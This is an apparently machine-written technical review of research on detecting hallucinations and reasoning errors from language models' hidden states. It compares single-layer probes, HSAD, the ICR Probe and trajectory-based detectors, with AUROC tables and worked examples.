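Liew and colleagues' own method adds a little random noise to the vectors for the question and measures how much this changes the gradient, the list of adjustments to the model's parameters that would make its answer more likely. The idea is that facts are stable because the model learns them from many varied contexts, while stubborn errors are brittle because it memorises them from a few. The method scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a rare fact may look just as brittle as an error. The idea also fits popular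 misconceptions poorly, because they appear in many contexts too.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but that consistent errors stay as frequent or become more so. All four types of detector in its tests struggled with consistent errors. A detector would therefore become less useful as models grow, even if it detected each type of error as well as before. Suppose a model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 consistent ones, and a probe's AUROC is 0.93 on the inconsistent errors and 0.69 on the consistent ones, the figures for Cheang and colleagues' two types. The probe's overall AUROC is 0.87. If a larger model makes only 100 errors of each type, the overall AUROC falls to 0.81.

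*Too Consistent to Detect* proposes also giving the probe hidden states from a second model. Different models often repeat different errors, so a falsehood that looks like recall in one may not look like recall in the other. This improved detection in three model families. It will help less with misconceptions common enough that both models have learned them.

### Compared with detectors that need no labels

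Even if trained probes respond mainly to recall, they usually outperform methods that need no labelled examples. In Luo and colleagues' tests on answers the models had written, an ordinary probe beat every label-free method on all four datasets, for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For Llama, the probe's average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.685 for the lowest probability the model gave to any token of its answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.528, barely better than chance.

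The probe's lead over the lowest token probability varied widely between datasets. On PopQA, which asks about subjects of very different popularity, Mistral's probe scored 0.874 and the lowest token probability scored 0.871. On HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several articles, the probe scored 0.832 and the lowest token probability 0.681. When errors come mostly from missing knowledge, the model's own uncertainty may already contain most of what a probe can find.

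Some published comparisons overstate the lead of probes over sampling methods. Aiersilan's linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000, and none of the sampling methods exceeded 0.541. But the sampling methods measured how much the model's own answers varied, while the labels applied to answers supplied by the dataset. A model that consistently answers "Canberra" gets the same sampling score whether the supplied answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney". Aiersilan points out this mismatch and does not treat it as a fault of the sampling methods.

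Probes also work on long texts, where sampling takes a lot of compute and a single answer can mix true and false claims. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) found that a light probe performed about as well as methods that draw many samples, though it needs only one. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) looks for invented details such as names and dates. Its trained detectors reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. Asking the models whether they had hallucinated gave an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

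The probe's advantage over agreement among samples is smallest on associated errors, where a detector is most needed. On these errors in Cheang and colleagues' study, Llama's probe scored 0.69 and agreement among samples scored 0.62. For Mistral, the scores were 0.63 and 0.62, so labelling 2,000 examples to train the probe improved detection very little.

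## Do single-layer probes miss reasoning errors?

A probe trained on factual questions usually misses reasoning errors, but a probe trained on reasoning problems can detect many of them from a single hidden state. The hidden state therefore often contains signs of the error, and the main limitation is that what a probe learns from facts doesn't transfer to reasoning. The probes that succeed mostly detect wrong results and are much worse at finding the step that caused them. Except where noted, the evidence in this section is about reasoning errors, though most of the studies count any wrong answer to a reasoning problem as one.

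### What one hidden state can contain

The charge depends on an argument that its supporters rarely write out in full:

1. A reasoning error lies in the relation between steps. In "2x = 8, so x = 3", the first equation is correct, and the second would be correct in another problem. Only the "so" is wrong.
2. A single-layer probe reads one hidden state, which belongs to one token.
3. Therefore, the probe can't detect the error.

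A single-layer probe can in principle detect a reasoning error, because the model computes each hidden state from all the text up to that token. Suppose the text contains "2x = 8" followed by "x = 3". When the model processes the "3", attention can bring in information from "2x = 8", and later layers may compute 4. The hidden state would then contain both the 3 from the text and the correct value, 4, and a probe could learn to flag the mismatch.

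The argument does establish the weaker claim that the state need not show the error, because the layers may never make the comparison. A model that had computed the 4 would probably have written it, so the errors that remain may leave only faint traces. A state from before the mistake can at most indicate that a mistake is likely.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests how much of a model's earlier reasoning a single hidden state carries, by taking a state from a run in which the model writes out its reasoning and inserting it into a run in which the model answers directly. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were enough to recover the answer. Some single states thus carry the outcome of many written steps, but most don't, at least in a form that the direct run can use. A probe's success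 will therefore depend heavily on which token it reads.

### A sum and its correct answer in one state

Addition is the clearest case in which a single hidden state reveals a faulty calculation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the small model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471. They read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its result, and trained probes to predict the result's first digit.

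One of their probes exploits the way the model seems to arrange digits in a circle. It computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle θ into a digit:

digit = 10 × θ / 360°.

A 7 therefore lies at 252 degrees and a 6 at 216. The researchers trained one such probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. If the model is about to write 698 for 327 + 471, the two probes should give 6 and 7 for the hundreds digit, and the detector flags the disagreement. Most versions of the detector were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers, and some approached 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

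Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe was adding the numbers itself rather than detecting what the model had computed. At layer 5, probes could recover each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe that could do addition should have found the correct result there. But accuracy on the correct result became high only in much later layers. The researchers conclude that the later states contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model sometimes fails to use.

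The next experiment used problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that need only addition. The model wrote each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were right 80% to 90% of the time, and detectors trained only on bare sums were right about 85% of the time. In another test, a detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those 200 were wrong. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, so errors were much easier to detect than to correct.

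Sun and colleagues studied mainly one model and one operation, so their experiments cover a narrow range of errors. A correct calculation can still be the wrong step. One GSM8K problem says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. If a model writes 48 + 48 = 96, it has used 48 for May instead of 24. The addition is correct, so a detector that compares the model's sum with the correct value of 48 + 48 would not flag the mistake.

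### Right and wrong answers along the way

A probe trained on whole solutions can also respond to mistakes like this one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to write long chains of reasoning, which often reach an answer and then try again. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to check whether the answer in each part was correct. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each part. In many cases, the best probe was linear.

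The table gives the AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning. MATH contains competition problems, AIME contains problems from a harder competition, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

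An AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics shows that a single state can contain signs of reasoning errors. The signal for logic puzzles is weaker, since even a probe trained on them scored only 0.67. That probe did better on mathematics than on logic, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain the low scores in the last column.

Transfer between reasoning tasks also varied by model. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K for this Llama model but only 0.55 for QwQ-32B. The AIME figures are less certain because they come from only 30 test problems.

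AUROC is more informative than accuracy here. The probe classified 80% of the parts correctly on MATH, but about 77% of the answers in its training data were correct, so a detector that never flagged an error would have been nearly as accurate.

The error signal seems to depend on how the model was trained. On MATH, probes did much worse on an ordinary Llama model than on one of the same size trained for long reasoning, even when the probes only had to predict whether the final answer was right. A probe's failure on an older model is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also finds an error signal in complete solutions, using a linear probe on one layer and only 100 training problems, but describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

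Zhang and colleagues labelled answers rather than reasoning steps, so training on their labels does not reward a probe for distinguishing a valid argument from a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer.

### From trivia to word problems

A probe for factual errors might also detect reasoning errors. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *No Answer Needed*, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then computed a mean shift, as in the previous section, between the questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, and scored each question by its position along that direction.

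The researchers learned the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and chose the layer that worked best there. They then applied the direction without further training to other datasets, including bare arithmetic such as 531 × 955 and the word problems in GSM8K:

| Model | Trivia | Bare arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
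| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The direction also worked on factual questions about which country a city is in (AUROC 0.73 to 0.88) and what year a person was born (0.68 to 0.83). About 2,560 trivia questions were enough to match the results from all 48,540, but the score on GSM8K's word problems stayed near chance however many were used.

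The probe works on bare arithmetic, so numbers alone don't make it fail. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the direction reflects how familiar a question is to the model. Training data contains 5 + 2 far more often than 531 × 955, just as it mentions famous people more often than obscure ones. The difficulty of a word problem depends more on how many steps it needs and how they fit together, which can't be judged from how familiar its wording is.

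Part of the failure comes from the choice of layer. When the layer was chosen for GSM8K instead of trivia, the trivia direction scored between 0.55 and 0.68. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, moving from layer 76 to layer 32 raised the score from 0.50 to 0.63. In Ministral 8B, however, the best layer was layer 2, where the model has barely begun to process the question, so the direction may be picking up something superficial, such as the length of the problem.

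Training on GSM8K itself also helped, though only moderately. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the scores to predict success or failure, a direction learned from GSM8K was right 65% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. The trivia direction was right 50% of the time. (These figures seem to give successes and failures equal weight. Otherwise, predicting failure every time would have been right 56% to 89% of the time.)

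This study tests whether a probe can predict failure from the model's state before the model has written any steps, when there is no error yet to detect. The prompt also asked for the final number alone, and without written working the models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems. The low scores in the last column are therefore good evidence against using a trivia probe to forecast failures on word problems, but weak evidence about whether probes can check finished solutions.

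### Different tasks, different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with finished answers in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear probes on seven datasets and three models, using the hidden state at or just before the token that ends the answer, so the probes had access to everything the model had written.

Probes trained on three sets of general factual questions worked fairly well on one another's data. Probes didn't transfer well in either direction between these sets and two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP. But the same was true of a set of biology questions, which are mostly about facts, so poor transfer isn't specific to reasoning. Lee and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that even the directions for datasets of factual errors and of unsupported replies were almost at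 right angles.

The researchers tried to make a probe work on a task it hadn't been trained on by training it on the six other datasets, by finding the best weighted combination of the six other probes, and by using a network that routes each answer to one of 16 small specialised probes. Each method left a substantial gap in performance. But a single linear probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the specialised ones. A developer who wants one probe for both facts and mathematics can therefore get most of the performance of specialised probes by including both subjects in the training data, but can't expect the probe to work on a third.

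"Orthogonal" in the title is too strong. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees, and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. Similarity between directions explained only about 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, give another reason not to rely on angles between directions. In two small models, they found cosines below 0.15 between directions learned from school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA. The science direction failed to transfer to TruthfulQA, but on related exam subjects it picked the correct answer 6 to 20 percentage points more often than the model's own probabilities did. A direction can therefore transfer despite a low cosine, so transfer has to be tested directly.

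Azizian and colleagues suggest that probes fail to transfer because hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters, but separation alone can't lower AUROC. Shifting every mathematics state by the same amount relative to trivia would add the same number to every mathematics score and leave their order unchanged. For AUROC to fall, the difference between right and wrong answers must point in another direction in the new task or be harder to detect.

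A shift matters once a user sets a threshold. When the researchers applied probes to a task left out of training, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of the tests. Setting the threshold more cautiously cut the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

### Written steps can hide a wrong fact

Writing out reasoning can also make factual errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with answers that followed written steps. Its main test used four models, three prompts that ask for steps, eight detectors, three sets of factual questions and a set of news articles to summarise. The test therefore covers false facts and unsupported summaries, not invalid inferences.

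In one example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. After it wrote steps that appealed to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", its answer was still wrong, but its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

Across 768 combinations of detector, model, prompt, dataset and method of labelling, AUROC fell in 440, or 57%. If written steps made no difference, it would fall in about half of them by chance, so the overall effect is modest. It varied considerably between detectors. The table counts the falls among 96 combinations for each and gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, before and after the instruction to think step by step:

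| What the detector uses | Falls, of 96 | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Token probabilities, adjusted using one layer | 68 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| The model's own check against sampled answers | 68 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Contradictions between sampled answers | 56 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spread of the sampled answers' hidden states | 48 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
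| Hidden states of one layer, without labels | 53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Attention in one layer | 41 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

AUROC for the eighth detector, which uses the model's stated certainty, fell in 42 of the 54 comparisons that the researchers list. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on internal states are among the more vulnerable, but they include token probabilities in that group. AUROC for the detector that uses one layer's hidden states directly fell in only 55% of cases, but it had little room to fall because the detector was barely better than chance to begin with.

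A multiple-choice experiment suggests why token probabilities become less useful. On a set of science questions, writing out reasoning steps raised Llama's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 0.86 to 0.77. Some of this drop in AUROC could be a selection effect, because the steps may correct uncertain mistakes and leave only the confident ones. But the steps also made a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning more confident in its mistakes, raising the probability it gave its chosen answer on questions it still got wrong.

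The study leaves out SAPLMA and other trained probes, partly because they generalise poorly to new tasks, so it provides no evidence that trained single-layer probes miss reasoning errors. It does give a reason to retrain such a probe when a model starts writing out its reasoning steps, because its hidden states and confidence both change.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The criticism that single-layer probes miss reasoning errors is strongest for probes that have to find a particular bad step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that a wrong final answer can have different causes. The problem may be too hard for the model, the model may have been unlucky and would succeed on another attempt, or one step may have ruined a solution that could still have succeeded until then. The last of these is closest to what most people mean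 by a reasoning error. Labels based only on the final answer don't distinguish between these causes.

One way to tell them apart is to have the model continue the solution many times from each step, as in the automatic labelling for process reward models. If most continuations from before a certain step succeed and none from after it do, that step probably contains the error.

The paper tests probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe trained in the usual way, on whether the final answer was correct, missed 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures caused by a single step. It missed 47% of those where another attempt would have succeeded. A probe can therefore have a good average score and still be poor at detecting reasoning errors.

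A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, reversed this order and was relatively better at detecting the single-step failures. The hidden states therefore contain information that the usual training doesn't extract, and the 81% is not a limit on what a probe could detect.

Locating the failing step was harder. For both models, no individual probe did so more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the solution. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to predict the failing step didn't beat that rule in any of ten runs. A hidden state can indicate that a solution has gone wrong without containing usable information about where, though these results don't prove that the information is absent.

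## Does tracking hidden states across layers detect more?

Detectors that read many layers often beat a probe that reads one, especially on questions unlike those in their training data. But when researchers test the components of these detectors, most of the gain seems to come from reading more of the hidden states, and less from tracking how those states change between layers. The published tests use short or ready-made answers, not written reasoning. The evidence on HSAD and the ICR Probe mostly concerns false answers to factual questions, while the evidence on the later methods mostly concerns wrong answers to science and common-sense questions.

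### Depth and reasoning time

Li and colleagues treat a token's passage through the layers as a signal in time, and compare it with the brain activity of a person who is lying. But all the layers run between one written token and the next. In "2x = 8, so x = 3", a detector that reads only the final "3" follows the computation for that token, not the step from the first equation to the second. The next section covers methods that follow the written steps, such as the one Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

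Tracking hidden states across layers could still help, because different updates can add up to the same hidden state. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is". Updates in the middle layers might strongly favour "Sydney" before later layers cancel them and favour "Canberra". The final state could then look much like one produced by updates that favoured "Canberra" throughout. A detector that tracks the updates could detect the reversal and treat it as a sign of uncertainty.

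Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, look for this kind of instability. They also look for the opposite pattern, in which the layers settle on an answer too early, as a sign of stubborn errors. On four benchmarks, their detector did better than others that read a model's internals. But it also uses the probabilities of the output, so its lead doesn't show how much the layers contribute.

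### HSAD turns the layers into a signal

HSAD reads the last token of an answer. From each layer it takes four vectors: the attention update, the running total after that update, the feed-forward update, and the running total after both. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each of the 4,096 positions in the hidden state yields a series of 128 values. HSAD treats each series as a signal and applies a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal contains waves of different frequencies:

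Y(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·kn/N).

Here x(n) is the nth value, N is the length of the series (128), and k is the number of full waves that fit into it. At k = 0 the wave is flat and Y is the sum of the values. Li and colleagues discard this constant component and keep the size of the largest remaining one, which reduces the 128 values to one number.

Four short signals show what this number measures. In the last row, the wave for k = 2 is +1, −1, +1, −1, so Y is 1 − 3 + 1 − 3 = −4, and its size is 4. (The component for k = 3 always has the same size as the one for k = 1.)

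| Signal | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | HSAD keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 8 | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A small neural network then receives the 4,096 numbers, one per position, and learns from labelled answers to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones.

HSAD gives the signals in the second and third rows the same number, although one rises and the other falls. This happens because reversing a signal, or flipping the sign of every value, leaves the sizes of its components unchanged. Losing the direction of change is a serious weakness in a method meant to capture how a state develops.

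The order of the four vectors creates another problem, because running totals alternate with updates. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 5 and a layer adds nothing to it. The four values for that layer are 5, 0, 5, 0, and at k = 2 they give 5 − 0 + 5 − 0 = 10, which is a strong wave even though the number never changed. Real updates aren't zero, but running totals tend to grow with depth, so HSAD's features may largely measure how big each number is, which is information a single-layer probe also has.

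Li and colleagues justify reading only the last token with a theorem that the last step of generation contains all the information from the earlier ones. Their proof shows that attention at the last token can draw on every earlier token, but not that the result keeps all their information, because attention takes weighted averages and different texts can have the same average. If the theorem were true, it would also weaken the case against static probes, many of which also read the last token.

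Blocking positions with large Fourier components also made the model fail questions it had answered correctly before, or switch from Chinese to English. These positions clearly affect the output, but a position that affects the choice of language may not indicate whether an answer is true.

### A large lead over weak rivals

HSAD had the highest AUROC in all eight comparisons that Li and colleagues made. The table sets it against the best of its ten rivals in each case:

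| Model | Dataset | HSAD | Best rival | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.825 | 0.813 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.921 | 0.734 | 18.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SciQ | 0.947 | 0.766 | 18.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | NQ Open | 0.883 | 0.657 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.815 | 0.714 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.867 | 0.802 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ | 0.855 | 0.771 | 8.4 |
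| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ Open | 0.807 | 0.627 | 18.0 |

The average lead is 13 points. The smallest, 1.2 points on TruthfulQA, could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues tested on 30% of that dataset's 817 questions, or about 245. With a test set that small, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of almost 3 points.

The larger leads may instead come from the choice of rivals. HSAD learned from labelled answers, using 70% of each dataset. Its strongest rival on Qwen, HaloScope, learns from unlabelled answers, and none of the ten rivals is an ordinary supervised probe on one layer. The table therefore can't separate the benefit of reading all layers from the benefit of having labels. The single-layer probes of Lee and colleagues scored about 0.94 on TruthfulQA with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had the easier task of judging answers supplied by the dataset, but their scores are high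 enough that the table should include a supervised single-layer probe.

When Li and colleagues tested parts of their method, HSAD did worse with the Fourier transform replaced by the largest value in each series. It did better as they sampled more layers, up to all of them. But they didn't compare HSAD with the same neural network trained on one ordinary hidden state, so their experiments show that HSAD makes good use of many layers but not that one layer would have been insufficient.

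Nor do the four datasets test multi-step reasoning, since they pose trivia, science and search questions with short answers.

### ICR Probe: comparing updates with attention

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each layer's update comes mainly from attention, which draws on the context, or from the feed-forward network, which is thought to add knowledge stored during training. The researchers reasoned that the balance between the two might differ when a model hallucinates. They couldn't simply divide each update into two parts, because the feed-forward network takes attention's output as input and may just reinforce it.

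Their method compares two patterns over the tokens of the context. The first is the layer's attention, averaged over its heads, which gives each token a share. The second measures how closely the update Δx points towards each token's hidden state. For token i and an earlier token j, it computes

p(i, j) = Δx(i) · x(j) / ‖x(i)‖

and then converts these values into shares that add up to 1. The method keeps the 20 tokens with the most attention and measures the distance between the two patterns with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

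JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the tokens. The divergence is 0 when the patterns match and 1 (using base-2 logarithms) when they don't overlap.

Suppose that at the last token of "The capital of Saudi Arabia is", a layer gives 90% of its attention to "Arabia" and 10% to "capital". If the update divides in the same way, the divergence is 0, and the researchers infer that attention drove the update. If the update instead divides 10% to "Arabia" and 90% to "capital", the average of the two patterns is 50% each and the divergence is 0.53, so they infer that the feed-forward network contributed more. That inference is indirect, since a feed-forward network could also add something that resembles the context.

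The ICR Probe averages these scores over the tokens to get one number per layer, then feeds those numbers to a small neural network. For Llama-3-8B, the network has 32 inputs, compared with 4,096 for a probe on one hidden state. Any advantage therefore can't come from having more inputs, although the 32 numbers are calculated from information in every layer and many tokens.

Unlike HSAD, the ICR Probe faced a supervised single-layer rival. The table gives its AUROC first and SAPLMA's second:

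| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.844 / 0.810 | 0.814 / 0.718 | 0.841 / 0.819 | 0.800 / 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.800 / 0.780 | 0.746 / 0.693 | 0.792 / 0.775 | 0.768 / 0.823 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.760 / 0.724 | 0.763 / 0.711 | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.733 / 0.765 |

The ICR Probe won ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average lead of 2.5 points over all twelve. It lost on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. The tests used the version of TriviaQA without supporting passages, so the models had to answer from memory. SAPLMA should do well here if single-layer probes mainly detect recall, as the evidence on factual questions suggests. But the pattern isn't consistent, because in further tests the ICR Probe beat SAPLMA on TriviaQA by about a point with both a smaller and a larger Qwen2.5 model.

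With the same Qwen model on TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 0.823, while the best rival in HSAD's comparison scored only 0.734. The two papers sampled and labelled answers differently, but a supervised probe like SAPLMA would probably have cut HSAD's 18.7-point lead considerably.

SAPLMA may not be the best single-layer probe. In tests by Lee and colleagues, regularised logistic regression on the best layer beat SAPLMA in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It won by 2.6 to 3.8 points, more than the ICR Probe's average lead over SAPLMA. However, Aiersilan found almost no difference between linear and neural probes, so the gap may depend on how carefully each researcher tuned SAPLMA. A lead of two or three points over SAPLMA is therefore weak evidence that tracking hidden states across layers improves detection.

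### What makes the ICR Probe work

On Gemma-2, the advantage over SAPLMA depended on attention patterns, which SAPLMA does not use. When the researchers replaced the real attention pattern with a uniform one, so that the score depended only on the updates and hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.799 on HaluEval, 0.777 on SQuAD, 0.783 on HotpotQA and 0.772 on TriviaQA. Tracking the updates alone was therefore slightly worse than SAPLMA's single-layer probe on every dataset except SQuAD.

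Using hidden states from all layers improved detection somewhat. On HaluEval, the score from the best single layer separated hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.769, while the trained probe on all layers reached 0.800, apparently on the same model, Qwen2.5. Removing the middle third of Gemma-2's layers reduced detection the most on three datasets, but on HaluEval removing the last third did, which suggests that the useful information is spread across layers.

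The ICR Probe still performed worse on datasets it hadn't trained on. For Gemma-2, its average AUROC fell by 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA. With Llama-3, an ICR Probe trained on SQuAD scored only 0.566 on TriviaQA, and one trained on HotpotQA scored 0.593. According to the paper's text, all these values exceed 0.6, but its table contradicts this.

### Truth as a Trajectory keeps only the changes

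In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem of poor transfer. They suspect that single-layer probes learn the wording of their training answers, because a hidden state contains so much information about particular words. This information should stay fairly constant from layer to layer, so subtracting each layer's state from the next should remove much of it and leave what the model is computing.

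For token t and layer ℓ, their method calculates the displacement

d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ).

It then joins the displacements into one sequence, with all layers of the first token followed by all layers of the second, and so on. A text of 20 tokens in a 32-layer model gives 640 vectors. A small network called an LSTM processes them one at a time, updating a running memory, and then outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

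The subtraction removes less than it appears to. If we add up all the displacements for one token, the middle terms cancel and leave

h(t, L) − h(t, 0),

where L is the number of layers. This is the final hidden state minus the token's starting vector. A classifier that sees every displacement could therefore, in principle, rebuild the final state except for the part the token started with. Differencing makes the wording harder to use, not impossible to recover.

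The test uses questions that come with candidate answers. One asks for the most likely effect if a planet rotates faster after a meteorite impact, and the right answer is that its days will become shorter. The model reads the question with each candidate answer, and the classifier evaluates the resulting hidden states. The researchers trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on eight others, including questions about everyday situations and the endings of short stories.

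They also tried several restricted versions. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the datasets left out of training, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the middle layer, last token (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Changes at one middle layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
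| Changes at all layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| Changes at all layers and tokens, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Changes at all layers and tokens, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| States at all layers and tokens, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

Reading all layers of the last token beat the linear probe by 3 to 5 points, which is good evidence that information from across the layers helps transfer. Order seems to help too, since the LSTM beat a network that ignored order by 4 to 6 points, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Giving the same LSTM the displacements in shuffled order would be a cleaner test.

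The last two rows test the main idea by using the same LSTM to read either hidden states or the changes between them. The version that reads states did better after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well after ARC-Easy, and worse after OpenBookQA. On average the two versions are within a point of each other, so differencing doesn't account for most of the gain over the probe. Damirchi and colleagues explain the OpenBookQA result by its format, which puts a relevant fact before each question and so gives a classifier more wording to rely on. If they are right, differencing is a safeguard for some training sets.

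None of the three simple measures of how hidden states change between layers detected hallucinations consistently across datasets. These measures were the size of each update, how quickly that size changed, and how sharply the updates changed direction. Update size was the most useful.

Using every layer has the practical advantage of not having to choose one. The best layer for a linear probe differed between datasets, and on ARC-Challenge the probe's accuracy ranged from 66% to 72% depending on the layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, 2026) addresses the same problem with less computation. Its method estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in at each layer, then picks the layer where that number first reaches a substantial peak. On question answering and summarisation, the layers it picked were at or near the best.

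### What a change leaves out

A displacement doesn't show where the hidden state was before it moved. Suppose one number in the state is positive when an answer fits the question and negative when it doesn't, and a layer adds 2 to it for two candidate answers. The number goes from −3 to −1 for the first answer and from −1 to +1 for the second, so the displacements are identical but only the second answer now fits. An LSTM could tell the answers apart by adding up all the earlier changes, but it would have to keep thousands of running totals in a memory of a few hundred numbers.

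*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), from the same Adelaide institute as Damirchi and colleagues, reports evidence of this loss. After training on ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on one layer picked the right answer to 69.0% of new ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 62.2% for the displacement method. The single state evidently held useful information that the LSTM did not extract from the changes between layers.

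Restoring the whole hidden state could also restore information about the answer's wording. To measure that risk, the researchers used regression to reconstruct each answer's wording from what a detector passes to its final decision stage. The hidden state that a probe reads accounted for 8.6% of the variation in wording, and the displacement detector's summary for 0.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hidden state is a raw vector of 4,096 numbers and the summary is a trained one of 256. Still, it illustrates the trade-off that a detector that keeps less of the state can learn less about wording but may miss more about correctness.

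Their detector tries to keep just enough. It combines three streams:

- Motion is the displacement method, unchanged.
- Region records roughly where the state lies. The detector takes the answer's last token at six layers, compresses those states into one vector z, and replaces z with the nearest of 128 learned reference points e(k), the one that minimises ‖z − e(k)‖. Two answers with the same nearest point look identical to this stream.
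- Direction keeps finer detail. The detector divides each state by its length, so that only its orientation remains, and compresses it to eight numbers. It does this at the same six layers for every token of the answer, then combines the last token with the average over all tokens.

A final network combines the three results into one score, and the candidate with the highest score is selected. Region and direction together add only 6.7% to the number of trained parameters in the motion stream.

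### Performance on unseen tasks

The researchers trained each detector on one of six datasets and tested it on the others, plus a set of story endings and a broad set of exam questions. The table shows the average percentage of questions for which Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states led the detector to the right answer, counting only unseen datasets:

| Trained on | Linear probe | Displacement | Three streams |
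|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
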